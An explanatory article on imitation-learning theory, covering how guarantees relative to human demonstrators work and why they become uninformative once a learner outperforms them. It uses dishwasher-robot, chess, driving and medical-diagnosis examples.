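# Performance guarantees relative to human demonstrators, and what happens when the learner outperforms them

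## What a guarantee relative to a demonstrator says

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone else performing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, helicopter flight and robot arms. Many researchers also describe the training of language models as imitation of text that people have written. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explains that imitation learning is appealing because in many tasks it is simple to show the desired behaviour but hard to write down a score that would produce it.

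When a system learns from people without ever receiving a score, theorists have little basis for guaranteeing that it will perform well in absolute terms. They usually guarantee that it will perform nearly as well as the people it learned from. This is a sensible measure of success while the system performs worse than those people. Once it outperforms them, the guarantee can still hold, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about how good the system is.

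### The terms, in one household task

Suppose a household robot learns to load a dishwasher by watching its owner. At each step the robot faces a situation (the dirty dishes on the counter and the dishes already in the racks) and chooses an action, such as putting a bowl in the lower rack. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The owner follows a policy too, even if they couldn't write it out.

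The true reward is the score by which people ought to judge the loading. Here it is one point for every dish that comes out clean and unbroken. The return of a policy, written J, is the total true reward that the policy collects in a run, averaged over many runs, because the dishes differ from evening to evening and the policy itself may involve chance. For a policy π and a run of H steps,

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

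where r₁ is the reward at the first step and E stands for the average. Some authors give later rewards less weight, among them Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation on robots that learn from people.

The owner is the demonstrator and the robot is the learner. A demonstration records the situations and actions from one of the owner's runs, in order, without the rewards. The robot sees where the owner put the bowl, but not how many points that earned. The comparator is the policy that a guarantee measures the learner against. Here it is the owner's policy, but it could also be a professional caterer's, or the best loading policy that exists.

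Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", which can mislead. Foster and colleagues stress that their expert is an arbitrary policy and that they do not assume it is optimal. The term therefore also covers an owner who loads the dishwasher badly, for example by blocking the spray arm with a saucepan every night.

### The four parts of the bound

The typical guarantee has the form

J(learner) ≥ J(demonstrator) − ε.

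The guarantee has four parts: the criterion J, the comparator, the margin ε, and the conditions under which the inequality holds. Many papers rearrange the inequality in terms of regret to the expert, J(demonstrator) − J(learner), and the goal is to keep this regret below ε.

The guarantee measures performance by the true reward, which the learner never observes, so the argument relies on behaviour instead. If the robot's runs are almost indistinguishable from the owner's, any score that depends only on what happens in a run must be almost the same for both. The theorem therefore holds for any true reward whose total for a run stays within a known range, from 0 to some maximum R.

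The margin depends on that range. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains the learner to predict the demonstrator's next action. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues obtain, in the favourable case, a margin proportional to R · log|Π| / n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose among. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore halves the margin. In other settings, the margin can be so wide that the guarantee is empty. If the owner scores 60 and ε is 70, the floor is −10, which even a robot that never moves satisfies. Brown found that two well-known early guarantees of this kind, by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng and by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire, were too loose to be useful in practice.

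The comparator can differ from the policy that produced the data. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner that sees only a noisy version of an expert and has to compete with the clean version. In the kitchen, the robot would watch a tired owner who puts one dish in twenty in a random place, and would have to match the owner on a good day. If the robot has only recordings, the number it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. As a rough illustration, an owner who slips on 5% of placements gets through 50 placements without a slip only about 8% of the time. Even a small improvement in the comparator can therefore require many more recordings. If the robot can ask the owner what to do in the situations it reaches itself, the growth is only polynomial.

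The conditions on a guarantee are easy to skip, but they often determine whether it applies. One common condition is realizability, which means that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. Another is that the learner and the demonstrator observe the same things. This fails if, for example, an owner leaves the blue glasses on the counter because they are hand-wash only, which a camera cannot detect. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) bounds the learner's shortfall when such hidden factors influence the expert. Without hidden factors, the bound reduces to the classic one, the training error multiplied by the square of the number of steps. Most theorems also hold only with high probability, since an unlucky sample of demonstrations can mislead any learner.

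Suppose the owner scores 60 and ε is 2, so the floor is 58. A robot that scores 59 satisfies the bound, and so does one that scores 85. If a faulty software update then lowers the second robot's score from 85 to 60, the household loses 25 clean dishes every evening, but the guarantee still holds. An engineer who monitored only the bound would see no reason to investigate. The floor also doesn't depend on the best possible score, so it would still be 58 if a caterer could get 98 from the same machine.

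### Three problems above the demonstrator's level

The example shows the most obvious difficulty, which is that the bound is true but uninformative. It rules out scores below 58 but places no limit on higher ones. Anyone who has measured the robot at 85 already knows more about its performance than they could learn from the theorem. Some methods, such as those that match the demonstrator's measured features, also limit the learner's performance from above.

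The margin can also mislead engineers who use it to rank policies. Brown tested this on a simulated highway, using a single 100-step demonstration of safe driving in which the car changed lanes at random and hit nothing. Brown then computed a worst-case bound on how far each of three policies could fall short of the demonstrator, based only on how often each policy occupied each lane or was in collision. A policy that kept to the right-hand lane and had no collisions received the worst bound, 5.51. A policy that tried to hit other cars, and averaged 42.75 collisions, received 4.11. The best bound, 1.93, went to a policy that ignored other cars and averaged 13.65 collisions. These bounds were correct, because leaving the demonstrated lanes could be that bad under a sufficiently perverse reward, and the safest policy resembled the demonstration least. A different bound, which gave more weight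 to rewards that would explain the demonstrator's choices, ranked the three policies correctly.

Whether people can judge the better behaviour is a separate question. The dishwasher is an easy case because anyone can count clean dishes. But suppose the true reward includes wear on the glaze that becomes visible only after five years, and the robot packs the racks in a way the owner has never tried. The owner cannot tell by looking whether the arrangement is clever or slowly ruining the dishes. J(learner) then has a definite value, but nobody knows it. The theorem still holds, but the obvious fix, replacing the floor with a more demanding target, requires some way to find out whether the learner has met that target.

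The remaining problem is that the learner reaches situations nobody demonstrated. This partly follows from outperforming the demonstrator. Two policies that act with the same probabilities in every situation the owner reaches will produce the same runs, and so the same return. A robot that scores 85 must therefore act differently from the owner in some situation the owner reaches, and the different action will often lead to a rack that appears in no recording.

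Much of the theory relies on the learner staying in situations that the recordings cover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that a learner that copies the expert's recorded choices has an expected shortfall of zero as long as every situation it visits is in the data. The proof then bounds the chance that it visits one that is not. Foster and colleagues describe a familiar problem, in which small early deviations lead the learner into situations where it imitates less accurately. These deviations are mistakes if the learner is weaker than its demonstrator, and more demonstrations make them rarer. But a stronger learner does better partly because of some of its deviations, and more recordings of the same demonstrator will not cover the situations they lead to.

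Sometimes the extrapolation goes well. Brown trained a scoring rule on ranked recordings of the video game Space Invaders, and the rule gave its highest predicted reward to a screen with every alien gone and the protective barriers intact. No demonstration had cleared the screen of aliens. This prediction was correct, but a guarantee relative to the demonstrators would not have helped establish that.

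The three problems need different remedies. A higher comparator would make the bound informative, but it would not help the owner recognise good work. Someone who could judge finished runs perfectly still could not tell the robot in advance what will happen in a rack no one has packed.

### When a floor is enough

There is still a good case for guaranteeing that a learner does at least as well as its demonstrators. Brown's example is a hospital robot that learns to lift patients from their beds by watching people do it. Brown wants a stricter guarantee before anyone uses such a robot, one that compares it with the best possible policy. But the hospital's greatest fear is that the robot will drop someone, which competent nurses very rarely do. A guarantee that the robot is no worse than the nurses addresses that fear directly, and it matters little that it can't distinguish an adequate lift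 from a superb one. Because the bound applies to the unobserved true reward, it also covers hazards that nobody thought to list, which a hand-written safety specification does not.

The protection this gives depends on the criterion and the margin. J is an average, so it can stay high despite a rare disaster. A dishwasher robot that scores 85 on 999 evenings out of 1,000 and floods the kitchen on the other one stays above the floor of 58 unless the true reward counts the flood as a loss of more than about 27,000 dishes. If it does, the range R grows from 100 to roughly 27,000, and the margin grows in proportion. The demonstrations that gave ε = 2 now give ε = 540, and restoring the old margin would take 270 times as many. The floor therefore protects well against disasters frequent enough to noticeably affect an average, but protecting against very rare ones requires either an enormous number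 of demonstrations or a criterion that treats the disaster separately.

### Physicians as the comparator

A recent medical diagnostic system performed well above a human reference point. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* presented results for the system, MAI-DxO, alongside a paper in *Science*. MAI-DxO works through simulated cases step by step, asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the expected diagnosis in 80% of fairly typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for physicians.

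A system would meet a requirement to be "no worse than physicians" if it diagnosed at least 47% of cases correctly. A later version could fall from 80% to 48% and still pass.

The study also shows how much the floor depends on the choice of comparator. On 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the system scored 83%. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, so letting them look things up raises the floor by 14 points. According to EconoTimes, the physicians worked individually and the comparison left out specialist teams, which would presumably set a higher floor on cases this hard. The criterion also counts only correct diagnoses, not treatment or patient outcomes.

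The system passed a human benchmark, but no theorem of the kind described above guarantees that result. The physicians supplied a score for comparison, and the system did not learn from how they handled the cases. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a design in which one underlying model plays five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another picks up to three tests a round, and a third argues against whatever the others favour. The remaining two watch costs and check the work. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the gain comes from stronger underlying models, and that the panel arrangement adds more.

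Microsoft could measure how far its system outperformed the physicians only because the benchmark included an expected diagnosis for each case. It now plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Real patients have no expected diagnosis to check against, so when the system and the physicians disagree, someone will have to determine which was right.

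## Guarantees from copying the demonstrator

Behaviour cloning trains the learner to predict the demonstrator's next action. It needs only recordings, with no reward, simulator or further help from the demonstrator, which makes it easy to use and very common. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that training a language model to predict the next token of a text (a word or part of a word) is a special case of behaviour cloning.

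### Why errors compound

A robot that puts a pan in the wrong place changes the rack it must deal with from then on, which can make further mistakes more likely, whereas a spam filter that misjudges one email is no more likely to misjudge the next. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that this feedback makes the bound on the learner's loss grow with the square of the task's length.

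Suppose that each of the T steps in a run is worth between 0 and 1 point, and that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Then

J(learner) ≥ J(demonstrator) − εT².

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the learner can lose 10 points out of a possible 100. If the 100 decisions had no effect on one another, it would lose at most 0.1 points at the same error rate.

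The difference comes from what happens after a mistake. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps averages 0.1 errors per run. In the worst case, all of these errors fall on the first step, so one run in ten goes wrong immediately and continues through situations that appear in no recording. The engineer measured the error rate only on the demonstrator's situations, so the proof has to allow for those runs losing all 100 points, an average loss of 10 points across all runs. If the errors fall evenly across the run, the worst average loss is about 5.

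Losses of this size can happen. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a problem devised by Kääriäinen, in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With the same error rate and length as above, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong items. Ross and colleagues also trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning algorithm that had full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so no recording showed how to get away from one. The copy often got stuck against obstacles, and more recordings of the planner did not help.

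The bound becomes less informative as the learner improves on its demonstrator, because ε counts every disagreement as an error. Suppose the owner scores 60 and the robot scores 85 by choosing a better place for one dish in twenty. Then ε is 0.05, the margin εT² is 500 points, and the floor is −440.

People are also inconsistent. An owner may put a mug on the left one evening and on the right the next. A learner that always makes the same choice must disagree with the owner half the time, even if both places are equally good. Syed and Schapire (2010), in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, proved a bound that covers such demonstrators, with a margin of 2√ε·T². They also proved a bound with a margin of 4εT³ + Δ, where Δ is the gap between the demonstrator and the best possible policy. If the demonstrator is nearly optimal, halving the error rate roughly halves this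 second margin, whereas halving the first requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. Both margins are far too wide to be useful in the example above, where 2√ε·T² comes to 632 points. A demonstrator who falls 30 points short of the best policy also adds 30 points to the second margin, so that bound gets weaker as the learner has more room to outperform the demonstrator.

### Asking the demonstrator for help

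One remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the learner actually reaches. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner first learns to copy the demonstrator from recordings. It then performs the task itself, and the demonstrator names the action they would have taken in each situation that comes up. The engineer adds these answers to the data, retrains the learner on all the data and repeats the process.

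Suppose the resulting learner disagrees with the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations that the learner itself reaches. Then

J(learner) ≥ J(demonstrator) − uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a badly placed bowl costs the owner at most two dishes, u is 2, and the margin in the running example falls from 10 points to 0.2. But if one wrong action can block the pump and ruin the whole load, u is 100 and the margin is 10 again. Querying therefore helps most when a competent person could recover from the learner's mistakes.

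Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, with a person demonstrating the steering on a track that floats in space. With behaviour cloning, extra laps of data did not reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of data.

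Querying the demonstrator is less useful when the learner could outperform them. If the robot finds a better place for a bowl, the owner names the usual place, and the next round of training tends to remove the improvement. The owner may also give poor advice about racks arranged in ways they never would have arranged them. The guarantee is still relative to the owner's policy, and a learner that agrees with the owner almost everywhere will usually score close to the owner.

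### Long tasks

Foster and colleagues showed that the gap between learning from recordings alone and learning with queries is smaller than theorists had thought. For more than a decade, the factor T² had seemed to show that learning from recordings alone was fundamentally harder. The older analysis gave a margin proportional to RT·log|Π|/n. Foster and colleagues removed the factor T and obtained the R·log|Π|/n described earlier.

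The older argument bounds the error rate at a single step, then multiplies by T to bound the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. They train the learner with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner gave to the demonstrator's action. The sum of this loss over a run measures how well the learner predicts the entire sequence of actions.

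Their proof then uses a symmetry. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner and the demonstrator produce the same run until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. The proof therefore doesn't depend on how the learner behaves after it first departs from what the demonstrator would do.

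Suppose a task grows from 100 steps to 1,000, each worth up to one point. To keep the same margin in points, the older bound requires 100 times as many demonstrations and the new one 10 times as many. If the total score stays between 0 and 100 regardless of the task's length, the new bound requires no extra demonstrations. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the normalised shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the runs.

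These results require that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and uses largely the same rule at every step. DAgger can still have an advantage if the learner needs a separate rule for each step. A demonstrator who acts at random is also harder to copy. The margin then shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, and when every step is worth a point, the number required can again grow with T².

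Foster and colleagues show that the growth is only linear if no single action changes the expected outcome much compared with the demonstrator's usual choice. This condition also rules out actions that are much better than the demonstrator's, so the guarantee is weaker when there is a lot of room for improvement, as in Syed and Schapire's result.

### Demonstrators that the learner cannot represent

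Rohatgi and colleagues studied how well behaviour cloning works when the learner cannot fully copy the demonstrator, as when a small language model learns from the full variety of text on the internet or a robot with a simple gripper imitates a human hand. They measured the mismatch between two policies with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 if the policies produce the same runs with the same probabilities and 2 if they never produce the same run.

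They found problems in which some policy available to the learner has a mismatch of at most ε², but behaviour cloning selects one with a mismatch of around ε²T. Over 100 steps, a mismatch of 0.001 could grow to about 0.1. In the worst cases, behaviour cloning learns nothing useful even though a good policy was available. One reason is that the logarithmic loss becomes infinite if a policy gives zero probability to a single recorded action, so training can reject a policy that is excellent everywhere else.

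Rohatgi and colleagues showed that the recordings contain enough information to avoid this growth with T, but the method that does so takes an impractical amount of computation. Any method that trains on the sum of its errors at each step has a worst-case factor that grows at least in proportion to T, even if it can query the demonstrator. For one simple class of models, they also proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can do substantially better.

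Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, consider learners with physical limits. A humanoid robot might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not to reach that point, so practising the second half would waste time. A robot that can't jump high enough to dunk a basketball should look for another way to score, such as a layup.

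The method infers a reward by searching for scores on which the demonstrator does better than the learner, and the learner then practises to improve on them. Practice can start from situations in the demonstrator's recordings, or from situations that a less skilled policy reached and the learner can also reach. The margin includes a term Tε_Π, where ε_Π measures how much the learner loses because its own policies cannot match the best available actions. This term grows with T rather than T², and it can be small even if the learner cannot copy the demonstrator's actions, as long as the learner can achieve comparable rewards in another way. Without some assumption of this kind, the learner may need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

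### Assuming structure in what counts as correct

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also moves the focus from actions to rewards. The learner sees a series of questions, each with a correct answer from a demonstrator. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or spacing, and the learner has to produce only one of them.

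The usual analysis assumes that the demonstrator chooses among these solutions using a policy from a limited set. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the rule for telling correct answers from incorrect ones comes from a limited set, and they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. A longer 2025 version of *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* explains why their assumption is weaker if the demonstrator is always right. Any small set of policies corresponds to an equally small set of rules, but a single rule is compatible with a huge number of policies, because the demonstrator can favour any mixture of correct answers to each question.

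Behaviour cloning can fail completely under this assumption. Suppose the only possible answers are 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules. The first rule accepts only 0, while the second always accepts both answers. If the first rule is true, the learner sees only 0s. These data fit both rules, so a learner that only fits the data may answer 1 to every new question and always be wrong.

Joshi and colleagues give each candidate rule a starting weight of 1. The learner chooses the answer whose accepting rules have the greatest total weight. It then sees the demonstrator's answer but does not find out whether its own was correct. It discards every rule that rejects the demonstrator's answer and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's answer.

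The learner's answer has at least as much weight behind it as the demonstrator's, so the update removes at least as much weight as it adds, and the total never grows. But the true rule's weight doubles every time the learner is wrong. After M mistakes, that weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the initial total N, the number of rules, so the learner makes at most log₂N mistakes. With a million candidate rules, that is at most 19 mistakes, however many questions there are.

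The guarantee still compares the learner with the demonstrator. This is no restriction if the demonstrator is always right, since nobody could do better. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the margin after n examples is on the order of √(Δ·log N/n) + log N/n, where Δ is again the gap between the demonstrator and the best possible policy. The margin shrinks more slowly when Δ is larger, so the guarantee is again tightest when the demonstrator cannot be outperformed. The method is also hard to use with neural networks, because a direct implementation stores a weight for every rule, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

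### Matching the demonstrator's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng had earlier made a more specific assumption about the reward in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their learner tries to match the demonstrator's average totals on a list of measured quantities, called features, rather than copy individual actions.

They assume that the true reward in a situation s is a weighted sum of k features, R(s) = w·φ(s). For driving, the features φ might record whether the car has just hit another car and whether it is in the middle lane. The learner knows the features but not the weights w. They fix the scale by requiring each feature to lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1.

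The feature expectations of a policy, written μ(π), are the average total of each feature over a run, with later steps counting for less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the return is the same weighted sum of their totals, J(π) = w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same return, whatever the weights. So the learner doesn't need to learn w if it can find a policy whose feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's, which it estimates by averaging over the recordings.

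The projection algorithm finds such a policy in the following steps:

1. Choose any starting policy and compute its feature expectations. This is the first "current point".
2. Subtract the current point from the demonstrator's feature expectations, and use the difference as the weights of a provisional reward.
3. Compute the best policy for that reward, and then its feature expectations.
4. Draw a line from the current point to the new policy's feature expectations. The place on this line nearest to the demonstrator becomes the new current point.
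5. Stop if the distance to the demonstrator is at most ε. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The learner can realise a point between several policies by mixing them. Before each run it picks one of the policies at random, with fixed probabilities, and follows it to the end. Once the distance is at most ε, the guarantee takes one line:

|J(learner) − J(demonstrator)| = |w·(μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator))| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε.

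The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because w has length at most 1 and the feature expectations are at most ε apart.

Because this bound is on an absolute value, the learner can be at most ε worse or ε better than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is poor, the learner can therefore do only slightly better. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, proposed an algorithm for the same setting that still limits how much worse the learner can be, but not how much better.

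In the kitchen, the ceiling can lead the robot to an absurd mixture of policies. Suppose the features are the numbers of clean plates and clean glasses, and the owner averages 36 plates and 24 glasses. The robot starts with a policy of leaving everything on the counter, which gives 0 and 0. The provisional weights are then 36 and 24, and the best policy for them might produce 54 clean plates and 36 clean glasses. The owner's averages lie two-thirds of the way from (0, 0) to (54, 36), so the distance is zero and the algorithm stops. The resulting mixture uses the better policy to load the dishwasher on two evenings out of three and leaves all the dishes on the counter on the other. On average the robot matches the owner exactly, even though it has already found a policy that is 50% better on both features.

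Abbeel and Ng also describe a way to avoid this, which is for the algorithm to return all the policies it has computed. At least one is guaranteed to score no more than ε below the demonstrator, and the guarantee puts no upper limit on its score, but someone has to examine the policies and choose one. That choice is easy in the kitchen, but it would be much harder if the robot's best policy had effects that the owner couldn't judge.

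The guarantee can also need a lot of data. Abbeel and Ng's formula requires about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features, a discount of 10% per step, a margin of a tenth of the largest possible return, and 95% confidence. This fits with Brown's finding that the bound was too loose to be useful in practice.

### How copying can outperform every demonstrator

Copying can nevertheless produce a learner that is better than everyone it copied. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of the questions and exactly two are right on 44.1%, so a learner that gives the majority answer is right 78.4% of the time. If all three people make the same mistakes, the learner is right only 70% of the time.

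Voting helps less when people share some of their errors. If the three repeat the same textbook on half of the questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time, and adding more people of the same kind cannot raise this above 85%. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each person is right only 40% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

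*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed how an ordinary copying model can take such a vote. A model trained on the pooled answers of several people learns the average of their probabilities. If two out of three people answer "yes", the model gives "yes" a probability of two-thirds. When it picks answers at random with these probabilities, it performs like the average demonstrator and cannot beat the best one. But lowering the sampling temperature shifts probability towards the most likely answers. Near a temperature of zero, the model almost always gives the majority's answer.

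The same method can improve on a single demonstrator. Suppose an owner knows the right place for every dish but puts 30% of them in a random place. The right place is still the owner's most common choice in each situation, so a learner that has seen enough recordings and always makes the most common choice will avoid these slips. However, it will repeat a mistake that the owner makes every evening.

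The behaviour-cloning guarantees also stop applying when the temperature is lowered, because they cover only a learner that samples from the probabilities it has learned. A learner at low temperature follows a different policy and may perform worse than the guaranteed minimum. With the three people who are each right 40% of the time, ordinary sampling is also right 40% of the time, but a low temperature reduces this to 35.2%.

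Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. They presented the games only as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish to get its own rating.

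At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. The first reached about 1450, some 450 points above the highest-rated players in its data, and should score about 93% against them under the standard rating formula. The models surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

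Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games that the 1000 model played against Stockfish's weakest level. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to just under 40%, but in some positions the gain was more than 5 percentage points. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. One would expect this if weak players often play reasonably but blunder at different moments, because a vote would then remove many of the blunders.

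Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its data were not diverse enough. In common positions, players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. If most 1500-rated players misunderstand the same positions, a vote preserves the misunderstanding. The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak, since it comes from three models and a measure of diversity that leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. A simulation with five artificial demonstrators supports the explanation, because the learner beat the best of them only when their errors were diverse and the temperature was low.

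Theorems about strong models trained by weaker supervisors rely on a related effect, in which the student filters out some of its supervisor's errors. In both cases, the improvement depends on the kind of errors made. A vote among dishwasher owners can eliminate careless placements, but it won't select a placement that none of them uses. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

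To guarantee an improvement, an engineer would need to know how much the demonstrators' errors overlap. The engineer cannot tell this from the recordings, because when three owners put a bowl in the same place, they may all be right or may all have learned the same bad habit.

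## Doing better than the demonstrator under every admissible reward

Recordings alone don't show whether a departure from the demonstrators is an improvement, so guaranteeing an improvement requires more information. Syed and Schapire asked the engineer to add only whether more of each measured quantity is good or bad. In the kitchen, the engineer doesn't have to say how many clean glasses are worth one clean pan. The learner looks for a policy that beats the demonstrator whatever their relative values are.

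### A game against the unknown reward

As in Abbeel and Ng's matching method, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so J(π) = w·μ(π). Syed and Schapire also scale each feature to lie between −1 and 1 and require the weights to add up to 1. No weight can be negative, so a harmful quantity, such as breakages, is included as a feature with its sign reversed. Any reward that meets these conditions is admissible.

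They then set up a game. The learner picks a policy, which may be a random mixture of several, and an imaginary adversary picks the admissible weights that make the learner look worst next to the demonstrator. The value of the game is

v* = max over π of min over w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ(demonstrator)].

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner has gained least. So v* is the largest improvement the learner can make on every feature at once.

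To see why v* is never negative, suppose the adversary chooses the weights first. The learner then faces an ordinary planning problem with a known reward. It can choose the best policy for that reward, which scores at least as well as the demonstrator. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the value of such a game is the same whichever player moves first, so v* ≥ 0 in the original order too.

The learner can approximate the best policy to within a margin ε, which gives

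J(learner) ≥ J(demonstrator) + v* − ε.

If v* is 0, this is the familiar lower bound. If v* is larger than ε, the bound is above the demonstrator's performance, even though the learner is not given the true weights.

### Two policies that are better together

Suppose an owner averages 4 clean pans and 6 bowls placed next to the spray arm. The engineer lists both numbers as good, the second because bowls near the spray come out cleanest. The robot can follow policy B, which averages 9 pans and 5 bowls, or policy C, which averages 3 pans and 10 bowls. (These numbers ignore the scaling of the features.)

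Policy B does worse than the owner if only the bowls matter, and policy C does worse if only the pans matter. If the robot follows B with probability p and C otherwise, it averages 6p − 1 more pans and 4 − 5p more bowls than the owner. The smaller of these gains is largest when they are equal, at p = 5/11. The robot then averages about 5.73 pans and 7.73 bowls, which is 19/11, or about 1.73, more of each than the owner. It therefore outscores the owner by about 1.73 on average under any non-negative reward weights that sum to 1.

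Now suppose the engineer was wrong about the bowls. The strong spray slowly wears away the glaze, and the true reward is a quarter of the number of pans minus three-quarters of the number of bowls. The owner scores −3.5 and the robot about −4.36. The theorem guaranteed a gain of 1.73 over the owner, but the robot did 0.86 worse because it deliberately put more bowls in the harmful place. With the correct sign on the list, the robot would have followed B every evening, gaining 5 pans and avoiding 1 badly placed bowl, and v* would have been 1.

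An engineer who is unsure of a feature's sign can list it twice, once with each sign, as Syed and Schapire recommend. Any gain on one copy is then a loss on the other, so the smallest gain cannot exceed zero, and even one such feature makes v* fall to 0. The robot could still follow B on four evenings out of five, which matches the owner's 6 bowls exactly and gives 7.8 pans, but this is no improvement if the true reward depends only on the bowls. If the engineer lists every feature twice, the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator. The guaranteed improvement therefore comes entirely from what the engineer knows about the signs.

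### Finding the mixture

A real task has far too many policies to compare in pairs. Syed and Schapire's algorithm builds the mixture by playing the game repeatedly:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights, and then its feature expectations.
3. Multiply each weight by a factor below 1, using a smaller factor for features on which this policy gains more on the demonstrator. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
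4. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The finished learner mixes the computed policies with equal probabilities. In the kitchen example, the algorithm starts with equal weights and chooses B. The robot gains pans and loses a bowl, so the algorithm shifts weight to the bowls. Once the bowls carry more than 6/11 of the weight, C becomes the better choice and the weight shifts back toward the pans. Over many rounds, the algorithm chooses B about five times in eleven.

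This works because the best policy for any set of weights beats the demonstrator by at least v* under those weights, so the learner gains at least v* in every round. The multiplicative weight update guarantees that, over many rounds, the adversary does almost as well as if it had put all its weight on the learner's weakest feature from the start. The learner's average gain on that feature is therefore at least v*, less a small error.

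The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. With the settings used earlier for Abbeel and Ng's method, Syed and Schapire's formulas require about 9,300 rounds and 10,800 demonstrations for ten features. For a hundred features, they require about 14,900 demonstrations, compared with about 166,000 under Abbeel and Ng's formula. Syed and Schapire think a better analysis would give Abbeel and Ng's algorithm the same reduction. But even the 10,800 demonstrations required for ten features are far more than most households could provide.

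These figures also assume that the learner already knows what each action leads to. If it has to learn this from the recordings, Syed and Schapire suggest trusting the recordings only for actions that the demonstrator took often, and treating every other action as a dead end. This keeps the guarantee, but the learner can improve on the demonstrator only by recombining familiar actions, so it cannot improve on an owner who always does the same thing in the same situation.

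### Learning from bad drivers

Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway. They listed speed, not touching another car, and staying off the grass as good features. One demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
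| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game-playing learner | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game-playing learner | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game-playing learner with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The matching method copied both drivers' faults. The game-playing learner halved the fast driver's collisions and eliminated the bad driver's completely.

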